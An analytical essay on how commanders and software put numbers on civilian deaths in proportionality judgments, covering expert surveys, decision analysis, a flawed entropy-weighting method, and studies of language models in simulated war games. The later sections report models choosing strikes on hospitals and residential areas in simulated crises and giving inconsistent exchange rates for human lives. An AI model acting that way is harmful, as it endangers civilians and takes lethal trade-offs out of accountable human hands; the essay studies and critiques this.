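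Analysts normally work in the other direction and infer her values from her answer. If she demanded a 95 per cent chance of success instead of 83, the value assigned to losing the pilot and aircraft would nearly quadruple, from −500 to −1,900. Few people can tell how differently they would feel about those two chances, so analysts usually combine several methods and ask the person to resolve the contradictions. DeWees and colleagues similarly propose refining commanders' values by showing them realistic hypothetical choices.

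### How many deaths experts would accept

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can supply such a number for the legal rule of proportionality. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The academics had published on the law or ethics of war, and about 70 per cent considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation.

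*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a report in Hebrew, describes the two scenarios. In both, State B has invaded State A without justification, and both sides have suffered heavy losses after two weeks of war. In one, State A can bomb the headquarters of State B's general staff, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it can bomb a fairly small air base, one of three, whose destruction would reduce State B's air attacks in the area. Both targets are next to densely populated districts, the chance to strike will probably be gone tomorrow, and State A has no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

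Participants could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number they named. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table gives the results for those who named a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of their answers.

| | Headquarters, median | Headquarters, middle half | Air base, median | Air base, middle half |
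|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| US citizens | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

The academics' limits for the headquarters differed by a factor of ten, even within the middle half of their answers. Some very large answers raised the officers' average to 11,448. Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters, so the medians are rough.

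Statman and colleagues looked for a group that did agree, meaning that the middle half of its answers spanned a range no larger than the median. Academics from outside the United States came closest, at 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. Americans named higher limits than the other respondents and agreed less with one another, while an academic's discipline and an officer's combat experience made no real difference.

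The experts did understand the principle. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while citizens divided fairly evenly between the two extremes and the answers in between. Academics and officers also tended to accept more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as they should if the headquarters is worth more. The officers' median answer was 50 for both targets, but the ratio of each officer's headquarters answer to their air base answer was above 1 on average.

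The researchers also varied details that should not affect the answer, such as which target came first, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether participants read an estimate of 30 deaths. They concluded that these details influenced the academics and citizens but not the officers. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the reported effects is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

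The disagreement about numbers, however, is large enough to change decisions. In the pilot's example, the close attack is the best choice if a bystander's death counts for between 50 and 300 points. Below 50, the long-range attack scores higher, and above 300 it is better to hold fire. Suppose the headquarters in the survey is worth 10,000 points. An officer who would accept 30 deaths to destroy it values each life at about 333 points, and one who would accept 200 values each life at 50. The first officer would have the pilot hold fire, while the second would rate the two attacks equally. These answers mark the ends of the middle half of responses, so a quarter of the officers surveyed would accept 30 deaths or fewer and another quarter would accept 200 or more.

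This calculation assumes that an attack stops being worthwhile at the largest permissible number of deaths. The survey didn't include a question about this, and a person can think an attack is permissible but not worth making.

Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. In a reply published with Statman and colleagues' report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of it to conflicting moral intuitions and part to different estimates of the military advantage. Participants could estimate the advantage differently because they were told that nobody could predict exactly how destroying the headquarters would affect the war. One officer may have imagined a quick victory and another a few days of confusion. A decision analyst would first ask for that forecast, then ask how many civilian deaths a particular result would justify. Experts might agree more about the values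 alone than these figures suggest, but we can't tell from this study.

### How circumstances change the answer

*When Do Their Casualties Count?* (Roblyer, 2009) reports two experiments with US officers and defence civilians at Air Force colleges, one with 187 participants and the other with about 170. Each participant considered an air strike in a fictional country. The target was a meeting of either two low-level insurgents or two deputy commanders, the strike was likely to kill either 5 or 30 civilians, and American forces were either winning or losing the war.

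Participants' support for a strike depended on both the target and the expected number of civilian deaths. In the second experiment, 84 per cent supported a strike on the deputy commanders and 48 per cent a strike on the insurgents. Raising the expected deaths from 5 to 30 reduced support from 74 to 57 per cent, much as in the first experiment.

But the participants don't seem to have counted every death equally. In the first experiment, they reported several times how strongly they favoured the attack, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell by 33 points when they learned that the attack would kill 5 civilians, and by 68 when they learned that it would kill 30, so six times as many deaths had only about twice the effect. The scale has a lower limit and doesn't measure utility, but the result fits other evidence that people respond less and less to each additional death. A flat −100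 for each bystander would correct this tendency in a commander who believes that every life counts equally, but would misrepresent the values of a commander who doesn't.

Participants also rated the civilian deaths as worse when the target was less important, at 7.3 out of 10 for the insurgents and 5.3 for the deputy commanders. If that reflected their real values, an analyst could not add up separate values for targets and lives. But Roblyer had asked them to judge the deaths in relation to the target, which may explain the difference.

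Roblyer expected people who thought they were losing to take more risks with civilian lives. In the first experiment, when the target was important and 30 civilians were at risk, 75 per cent of those who were losing supported the strike, compared with 54 per cent of those who were winning. He reports a highly significant effect, but the two groups had only about 55 members in total, and a simple comparison of the percentages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In the second experiment, the difference almost disappeared. When the target was unimportant and 30 civilians were at risk, support in that experiment was lower among those who were losing (25 per cent) than among those who were winning (38 per cent), a difference of two or three people in groups of about 20.

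Even a clear effect would not have proved that people were acting irrationally, since a target may matter more to the side that is losing. Still, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that soldiers under threat are more permissive than they would be if they considered the question calmly. This is a good reason to elicit values before an operation, when people have time to think, but the cancelled raid showed that it is dangerous to apply those values later without checking whether circumstances have changed.

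### Whose values should count

DeWees and colleagues want the responsible decision-maker to supply the values, but the survey suggests that bystanders' safety would then depend heavily on which officer decides. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasises that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, although both apply the same legal principle.

The government could also supply the values, since it chooses the aims of the war and can impose the same values on every unit. Armed forces already require approval from higher up when they expect more than a set number of civilian deaths. A public survey is another possible source, but it would normally question people in the attacking country, not those near the target. Bystanders have no say under any of these arrangements.

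The law limits the values these people can choose but does not supply a complete set. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign in Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian harm the same relative values. It suggested using those of a "reasonable military commander". Statman and colleagues' results show that experienced commanders also differ widely from one another, so this standard still leaves a wide range of possible values. Some lawyers find more specific requirements in the law. *Collateral Kids*, for example, argues that international humanitarian law requires attackers to give children's lives greater weight, which a flat −100 for every bystander would not do.

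The values in the pilot's example also favor one side of a dispute over how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', since they count the loss of the pilot and her aircraft as heavily as five bystanders' deaths. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who worked on Israeli military ethics, argued in 2005 that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should accept the same risks to protect foreign civilians as they would to protect their own. A commander who shared Margalit and Walzer's view might still choose 500 and 100 if the aircraft itself accounted for most of the 500, but she would need to state that reason.

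Dividing the job of setting the values seems more sensible than giving it all to one person. A government could set the value of a bystander's life for every unit and leave commanders to set the value of each target. But a commander who wants to attack could get round the government's figure by exaggerating the target's value. Kremnitzer warns in his reply that people tend to overestimate military advantage anyway.

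### Lives and missiles on one scale

All these arrangements assume that a common scale exists. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. Suppose a commander can't say whether destroying a missile battery is worth a bystander's life. If attacking and not attacking were equally good, a slightly better result, such as destroying the battery and a supply truck, should make her favour attacking. If she still can't say, the two options were not equal, and no numerical value for the bystander's life describes her view.

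A decision often doesn't require an exact number, however. If a commander is sure only that a bystander's death counts for between 50 and 300 points, that is enough for the pilot to choose the close attack. Accepting a range helps a commander who finds the comparison difficult, but not one who believes the values can't be compared at all.

Kremnitzer suggests translating military advantage into lives saved wherever possible, so that both sides of the comparison are measured in lives. He also proposes asking how many of our own civilians' deaths we would accept as justified if the enemy gained a similar advantage by attacking us. Both suggestions make the comparison easier to understand, but someone still has to forecast how many lives an attack would save and decide whether a soldier's life counts the same as a foreign civilian's.

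### Whether pricing a life wrongs the person

Other critics accept that a number can be put on a life but think it wrong to do so. Kant wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity, and that whatever has a price can be replaced by something else of equal value. On this view, a utility function that lets enough destroyed missiles outweigh a bystander's death treats her as replaceable. Many people react similarly. In experiments published by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving money. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for long, even when he then saved the child.

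Governments put values on lives when they regulate dangers. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at 13.2 million dollars. Officials use this figure to compare small reductions in risk for many people with the cost of achieving them, not to set a price for permission to kill someone. Without it, they might spend a fortune preventing one death and neglect a cheap way to prevent fifty.

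Differences between road safety and war weaken the comparison. The people a road-safety rule protects also use the roads and pay for them, and regulators base the value partly on what such people will pay to reduce their own risk. A bystander near the missile battery normally gains nothing from its destruction and hasn't agreed to the risk. A better answer is that the calculation doesn't have to override her rights. An armed force can first rule out the attacks that would violate them, then use the calculation only to choose among the rest.

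Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being must make any decision to use lethal force, and must take responsibility for each life lost as part of that deliberation. His argument counts against pre-set values even when a person chose them, because that person did not deliberate about the particular people the attack kills.

### A legal judgment or a ratio

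The treaty term "excessive" raises a separate objection. The Israel Democracy Institute quotes Sulitzeanu-Kenan as saying that nobody can name the "coefficient" that would turn military value into a permitted number of deaths. The legal scholar Amichai Cohen argues in his reply to the study that this is a problem only for those who expect the law to contain such a coefficient. On the view he describes, the drafters left the term vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. Commanders must gather intelligence, plan to reduce the harm and give warnings where they can. The officer who knows most about the likely effects on civilians should make the decision, and the armed force must investigate afterwards. According to Cohen, the few people whom international courts have convicted of breaking the rule had failed to take precautions. He says no court has convicted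 anyone simply because the number of deaths was too high.

This explains why lawyers can work with a rule whose numbers nobody agrees on, but it gives civilians little protection from a careful attacker who knowingly accepts too many deaths. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan say that experts agree about extreme cases, and think the rule's drafters may have had only those in mind. They also suggest that states in doubt should hold back unless their existence is under threat. A large number of expected deaths can therefore at least be a reason for a lawyer to look at the attack.

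### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, so how an analyst asks affects the result. If so, elicitation is harder than it would be if people had fixed values to uncover.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic gave an example in 1988. They described two road-safety programmes for a country with about 600 road deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 for 55 million dollars a year, and the other to 570 for 12 million. When people had to choose, about two-thirds picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of them gave an amount that implied that they preferred the programme that saved more lives.

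This is awkward for DeWees and colleagues. Their commander would first assign points, which is similar to filling in the missing cost, and then check them by comparing outcomes, which is similar to choosing. The check may well reveal a conflict, but it can't show which answer expresses her real values, and neither answer does if she has no settled values.

John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade accepted in 1999 that people construct preferences. They concluded that analysts should help people do this well by getting them to consider the important consequences, asking for their values in more than one way and making them face any conflicts. This takes hours that a commander under attack doesn't have. The analyst also helps shape the result, so a reviewer needs to see the questions as well as the answers.

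### Stating the trade-off

The main reply to these objections is that people make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. If the pilot attacks from close range, she acts as though a bystander's death counts for less than 300 points, and if she could attack this way but holds fire, she acts as though it counts for more. Once somebody states the number, others can challenge it. A superior can ask why one squadron counts a bystander's death as −100 and another as −20, a difference that might otherwise go unnoticed, and an investigator can compare the value a commander recorded with the attacks she ordered.

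This is a good argument for stating trade-offs, but it has limits. A single decision shows only that the value is above or below some figure, and only if the pilot accepts the rest of the calculation. Someone who refuses on principle to kill bystanders isn't making a trade-off, so the refusal doesn't reveal a value. Scrutiny also requires access to the values, and governments usually classify their proportionality assessments, partly so that enemies can't predict their attacks and partly to avoid lawsuits. DeWees and colleagues call for transparency but don't say whether anyone outside the armed forces would see the numbers. Finally, a record that helps people question a decision afterwards may not be good enough for a machine to act on.

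### Reliability and authority

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *In Bello Proportionality*, argue that the wide disagreement in the survey casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics rather than numbers. Virtue ethics is the tradition in moral philosophy that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the commander acted as a just and humane person would have acted in her position. Such a person would presumably look hard for a less harmful option and be willing to give up an attack even if she could defend it on paper.

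This approach suits a person weighing the case in front of her much better than a machine using pre-set values, because nobody can encode character in a utility function. It also fits Cohen's emphasis on care. But it doesn't remove the disagreement, since two conscientious commanders could still set limits of 30 and 200 deaths, and the people living beside the headquarters need to know which limit applies.

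The survey undermines one possible reason for leaving values to humans, that humans can be relied on to get them right. Officers who understood the rule and read about the same headquarters gave very different answers, and there is no independent test of which answer was correct. However, DeWees and colleagues base their case on responsibility, not on human reliability.

Someone responsible for a decision can have authority over it even when experts disagree. A finance minister may decide how much to spend on hospitals and roads, although economists disagree about the right amounts, because she holds the office and has to answer for the result. A commander similarly has authority over the values in an attack because her government can dismiss her and a court can try her. A machine could be more consistent than the officers in the survey without being answerable to anyone. But this argument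 supports the authority of a particular office, not of humans in general. When officers' answers differ this much, a rule that "humans set the values" gives bystanders little protection unless it specifies whose values apply.

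## When algorithms supply the values

DeWees and colleagues leave value judgments to people because somebody has to answer for the decision. But a weight in software can act as a value trade-off even if no commander chose it. Some researchers propose calculating such weights from data. A language model that recommends one attack over another also applies a trade-off, usually one that nobody has written down.

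### Weights calculated from simulations

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass of the University of New South Wales in Canberra consider a headquarters that wants to test plans or AI systems in thousands of simulated situations. Many of these involve an ethical choice, and no commander has time to weigh them all. The researchers would therefore use human judgment before and after the simulation. Beforehand, people design measures of what matters ethically, such as harm to civilians. Afterwards, the commander chooses from a few options the simulation has produced.

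During the simulation, software has to combine the measures into one score, so it needs a weight for each of them. These weights are value trade-offs. If protecting troops has a weight of 0.6 and sparing civilians a weight of 0.4, one point of troop protection makes up for one and a half points lost on sparing civilians. Akay and colleagues calculate the weights from how much each measure varies. Their main formula works like this:

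1. The software runs each alternative through many situations and records its utility on every attribute, such as troop protection.
2. For each attribute and alternative, it calculates the variance, which measures how widely the results spread around their average.
3. It divides each variance by the attribute's total across all the alternatives, so that each alternative has a share, *p*, and the shares add up to one.
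4. It uses these shares to calculate the attribute's entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is divided among the alternatives.
5. It divides the attribute's entropy by the sum of all the attributes' entropies. The result is the attribute's weight.

The entropy of an attribute is

$$E = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *i* runs over the alternatives. With two alternatives, it is 1 if they have equal shares and 0 if one of them has all the variance.

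In an invented example with two attacks and two attributes, troop protection has a variance of 0.04 under both attacks, so the shares are 0.5 each and the entropy is 1. Sparing civilians has variances of 0.09 and 0.01, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is about 0.47. Dividing each entropy by their sum, 1.47, gives weights of about 0.68 for troop protection and 0.32 for sparing civilians.

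Akay and colleagues write that an attribute with similar variance under every course of action deserves less weight, because it does little to distinguish the alternatives. But their formula gives such an attribute the most weight.

### The paper's own example

The paper's worked example has the same problem. In it, an autonomous weapon faces an armoured formation, and two scenarios are ranked by how favourable they are for using the weapon. The first emphasises force protection, which stands for military advantage, and the second is more ethically complex. The data are 1,200 random draws, not results from a working simulation.

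Force protection has variances of 7.0 and 2.5 in the two scenarios, and proportionality has variances of 1.0 and 4.0. The two variances are closer in ratio for force protection, which gets the higher weight, 0.54 against 0.46.

Akay and colleagues offer two other formulas, and the table shows the results of all three. The last row is not in the paper. It replaces each entropy with one minus the entropy, a simple way to make the formula do what Akay and colleagues describe.

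| Weights based on | Force protection | Proportionality | Score, scenario 1 | Score, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from the other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| One minus entropy | 0.38 | 0.62 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

Correcting the formula reverses the ranking. Scenario 1 comes first only if force protection has a weight above 0.46, so the choice depends on a calculation that doesn't match the explanation given for it.

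The weights in the second row are equal because the printed formula always gives every attribute the same weight. For each attribute, it takes the entropy and subtracts one minus the entropy of every other attribute. With two attributes, this gives *E*₁ − (1 − *E*₂) for one and *E*₂ − (1 − *E*₁) for the other, and both equal *E*₁ + *E*₂ − 1. The results are also equal with any larger number of attributes.

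The third formula uses an expert's prediction of how the variance of each attribute will divide between the scenarios. An attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from the prediction. For proportionality, the expert expected shares of 0.1 and 0.9, and the simulation gave 0.2 and 0.8. The prediction for force protection was closer, so proportionality received almost all the weight. Akay and colleagues take the reversed ranking as a sign of how important human judgment is.

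But the expert was never asked how much proportionality matters compared with force protection. If she had understood the ethical measure perfectly and predicted 0.2 and 0.8 exactly, proportionality would have received no weight, and scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8.

### Is importance already in the utilities?

Akay and colleagues accept that their weights differ from what a person considers important. They reply that the decision-maker has already approved the measures, and that the range of each measure reflects its importance. The software's weights then only add information about how well each attribute discriminates.

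This reply is partly right. If a commander decides to count civilian harm ten times as heavily and multiplies all the utilities for that attribute by ten, each of its variances rises a hundredfold. Their shares and the weights stay the same, so her tenfold increase carries through to the final score.

However, the weights then change her values a second time. Suppose she has set her utilities so that one bystander's death cancels out one destroyed missile, as in the pilot's example. If the software gives missiles a weight of 0.68 and bystanders 0.32, a death now counts for less than half a missile. If her utilities already reflect how important everything is, the weights should be equal. The method also requires every utility to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves little room to express importance through the range of utilities. The utilities in the worked example average between 4 and 15,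 which breaks this requirement.

A more basic difficulty is that variation doesn't measure importance. Suppose one attack nearly always kills ten bystanders and another nearly always kills none. A commander would want to know this before anything else. But the paper's weights ignore averages, and both variances are small and similar, so by the paper's reasoning civilian harm should count for little.

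Akay and colleagues give an example in which casualties should get less weight because they are high in every military scenario. But a harm common to every alternative cancels out whatever its weight, so there is no need to reduce the weight. And if holding fire is one of the alternatives, the harm isn't common to all of them.

Whoever designs the simulated situations also influences the weights, probably without meaning to. For example, adding more night attacks could change how much civilian harm varies under each alternative, and therefore how much harm the software allows in exchange for a military gain.

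In the original proposal, the commander's final choice provides some protection, although she sees only the options that scored well. Akay and colleagues then suggest that an autonomous system, with or without an expert's predictions, could run its own simulations, derive the weights and decide whether to fire at a target. In that version, no person would set the trade-off or review its result.

### A running score for proportionality

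*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) goes further and gives proportionality itself a score that changes over time. It simulates a planner and an AI system preparing a cyber-attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city, where the attack could also cut hospital data links. Equations track the planner's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, trust, workload and the AI's authority. The score compares military advantage with collateral damage. It is positive for 44 per cent of the planning period, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team should delay, abandon or replan the attack.

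That is a cautious conclusion, but the score is a poor basis for it. Military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has. When trust collapses, the AI loses authority and the military advantage becomes negative, even though the air-defence network hasn't changed. Less help from the AI might make the attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make success worthless. By the same logic, giving the AI more authority would make the attack look more proportionate without making any civilian safer.

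The paper gives no formula for the score, so a reader can't tell how much collateral damage offsets a given military advantage. That trade-off is the value judgment a commander or lawyer would need to examine. The 44 per cent also has no legal meaning, since being proportionate for most of an hour doesn't make an attack lawful.

### Language models in simulated crises

Akay and colleagues set out to make a calculation, as did Maathuis and Cools. But when a planning tool uses a general-purpose language model, the trade-off comes from the model's training, and people can only infer it from the options the model selects.

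Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. Each model played 30 simulated crises. Each crisis began when one of six fictional countries attacked another. The model then controlled all six for 14 turns. In each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, and five purely civilian targets such as hospitals.

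Drinkall measured tolerance for civilian deaths by giving each dual-use and civilian target a number of expected deaths, an idea adapted from US military casualty cut-off values. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a hospital as 210 and a residential area as 221. A model's tolerated harm was the average number of expected deaths over the strikes it chose.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | LLaMA 3.1 |
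|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per crisis | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Crises with at least one civilian strike | about 1/3 | about 1/6 | about 2/3 |
| Dual-use strikes per crisis | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets, and did so more often as a crisis went on. Across the models, the chance that a turn included at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four turns to 25 per cent in the last five. The region named in the scenario made little difference. Drinkall concludes that an armed force choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

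The counts of civilian strikes support that conclusion better than the casualty figures do, because the models were never given the casualty figures. The description of a strike on a railway station mentioned delays to equipment and passenger services but no deaths, so a model's choice of that strike doesn't show that it would choose to kill 30 people. Most descriptions of civilian strikes did mention civilian casualties or harm. The hospital description mentioned only the loss of emergency care, but it made clear that the target was a medical complex.

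The figures are rough. Drinkall averaged the three deadliest suitable events he found for each type of target in a database of armed conflict. For hospitals, these events killed 60, 100 and 471 people, so one event accounts for most of the average. Some labels are also inconsistent, as the value of 64 is for a commercial airport in the main text but a refugee camp in the appendix. Because a strike on a city counts so heavily, a few can greatly change the average for a set of strikes. Ten strikes on power stations average 10 deaths each, but replacing one with a strike on a residential area raises the average to 31.

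Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half of the listed actions were strikes. Since one model controlled every country, an aggressive model also faced aggressive opponents, which could exaggerate the differences between models. However, six countries with three actions per turn over 14 turns could take up to 252 actions per crisis, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were a small share. No people played the same crises, so it is unknown whether officers would have done better.

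### Knowing the rule and applying it

Newer models have replaced the three that Drinkall tested, and may behave quite differently. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the US military's law-of-war manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Scores ranged from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Among the more recent models, GPT-5 Mini scored 94 per cent and Claude 4.5 Haiku 93 per cent. The test included none of the large flagship models released in 2026.

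These are good scores, but the questions are about rules rather than trade-offs. In one, an attack with a significant military advantage will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, which a commander already knows. She still has to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive, which the question doesn't cover. Some questions have nothing to do with force, such as one about officials checking a general's financial disclosures.

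A model can also answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. GPT-4o shared the top score in this test, yet attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's crises. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when a question required weighing competing values, and warn that a strong score isn't evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

More recently, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reported systematic differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. Claude managed escalation much as skilled people do, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini was more Machiavellian. A nuclear crisis is very different from an attack on a missile battery, but the result supports Drinkall's point that one model can't simply substitute for another.

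### Exchange rates for lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues look for a model's values more directly. They ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fit the utilities that best explain its choices. They then use these utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

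An armed force would want to know if a planning tool had a bias like that, but an exchange rate is useful only if it holds when the model does real work. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models the same questions directly and as part of a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

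The broad order of outcomes hardly changed across the five contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes did. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The rate between money and a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. When the task was a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. In three of the other contexts, it did so for none of them.

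A change of this size could reverse the pilot's decision. The close attack is best if a bystander's death counts for between 50 and 300 points. A model that valued it at 130 points in one context and 2.47 times as much, or 321 points, in another would recommend the close attack in the first and holding fire in the second. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test a military context, so the rates they measured may not apply to a planning tool.

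Answers can also change when the context stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. The model chose the sacrifice 30 per cent of the time, but 14 per cent of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. The paper suggests that hidden changes in OpenAI's servers might explain such shifts. GPT-4o is an old model, but an armed force that rents access to a newer one could face the same problem.

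*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a mismatch between the utilities fitted to models' stated preferences and the models' behaviour. A reviewer therefore can't rely on asking a model how much a life is worth, and needs to examine its recommendations.

### Recovering a trade-off from recommendations

Medical researchers have found a way to do this that should transfer fairly easily. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied emergency triage, where a model can either miss an emergency or send someone to hospital needlessly. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for its recommendation. By the same rule as for the white vans, if a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer the patient when

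$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If *k* is 5, for example, that means any probability above about 17 per cent. Comparing a model's probabilities with its recommendations across 1,248 versions of the cases showed which *k* best fitted its behaviour.

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When nobody specified *k*, it varied considerably from model to model and also changed with how much reasoning the model did. On the cases where doctors had no doubt, all the models ranked patients well by risk, so their recommendations differed mostly because they weighed the two errors differently.

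A reviewer could test a targeting system in the same way. With the values used earlier for the vans, the system should recommend an attack only when the probability of a threat is above 80 per cent. Suppose the reviewer finds that it starts recommending attacks at 30 per cent. If stopping a real threat is worth 100 points, that threshold implies a penalty of only about 43 points for attacking a harmless van, instead of 400, since 43/(100 + 43) is about 0.3. Nobody may have chosen that figure, but a commander who sees it can reject it.

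The study also offers some support for having people state their values. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which *k* to use, most changed their recommendations in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted less than it should have, especially when the requested *k* was very high or very low. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded when their reasoning was minimal or switched off. So a commander who enters her values can't assume that the system is using them.

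The method has limits. It assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports and has one consistent trade-off. Yamin and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service they also examined, may not have had one. Deciding whether to make a referral is also simpler than choosing among attacks that differ in their risks to pilots, bystanders and the mission.

### What to ask about an unstated value

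- **Who chose it?** "The data" or "the model" is not an answer. If software calculated a weight, the reviewer should ask for the formula, work through a small case by hand, and check that the weight moves in the direction the designers say it does.
- **What else changes it?** A weight that shifts when someone adds an alternative or another batch of simulated situations is partly a product of the test design.
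- **At what probability does the system recommend an attack?** The answer gives the implied cost of a mistake, which the commander can compare with her own.
- **Does it respond to deaths at all?** Raising the expected deaths while keeping everything else fixed should never make an attack more attractive. This is a low standard, but it needs checking with real recommendations and not only with stated preferences.
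- **Does the value hold in use?** The reviewer should repeat the test in the format the staff will use, late in a long exercise as well as at the start, and again after every update.
- **Can the commander replace it?** If she enters a different value, the recommendations should change by about as much as the new value implies.
- **Will anyone answer for it?** If no officer is willing to adopt the number as her own, the system shouldn't use it to rank attacks. It can still show her the outcomes and their probabilities and leave the ranking to her.

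## Combining the numbers and testing the result

Once the commander has supplied values and somebody has estimated the probabilities, the calculation is easy. In the pilot's example, the close attack scores highest with 20 points, followed by the long-range attack with 5 and holding fire with 0. But most of the numbers behind those scores are partly guesses, and a reviewer needs to know which guesses the result depends on. Sensitivity analysis identifies them by varying one number at a time to see where the best choice changes.

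### Changing one number at a time

Let *b* be the number of points deducted for a bystander's death, and keep the value of losing the pilot and aircraft at −500. The close attack then scores 30 − 0.1*b* and the long-range attack scores 45 − 0.4*b*. These scores give the range of 50 to 300 points within which the close attack is best. Two officers who put *b* at 80 and 250 disagree seriously about ethics but would order the same attack, so they don't have to settle their argument before the pilot takes off. If they put it at 40 and 60 instead, they would order different attacks, even though they may think they nearly agree.

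The other inputs have switching points too. With *b* at 100, for example, the close attack scores 100*p* − 60, where *p* is its chance of destroying the missile. It scores lower than the long-range attack when *p* is below 0.65.

| Input | Figure used | The choice changes | New best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the missile, close range | 0.80 | below 0.65 | Long range |
| Chance of losing the aircraft, close range | 0.10 | above 0.13 | Long range |
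| Expected bystander deaths, close range | 0.1 | above 0.25 | Long range |
| Chance of destroying the missile, long range | 0.50 | above 0.65 | Long range |
| Chance of losing the aircraft, long range | 0.01 | never | |
| Expected bystander deaths, long range | 0.4 | below 0.25 | Long range |
| Value of destroying the missile | 100 | below 75 | Hold fire |
| Cost of losing the pilot and aircraft | 500 | above about 667 | Long range |

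A reviewer should compare each switching point with how wrong the figure could plausibly be. If hundreds of test firings put the chance of a hit close to 0.80, it is unlikely to be below 0.65. The chance of losing the aircraft is a much bigger worry and should be checked first, because it could easily be 0.13 instead of 0.10 if the enemy has moved in another battery.

It is also one of the probabilities that DeWees and colleagues would leave to machines. The weight given to a bystander's death, which they reserve for people, could nearly triple without changing the decision. So their division specifies who should supply each number, but not which numbers most need a person's attention in a particular case.

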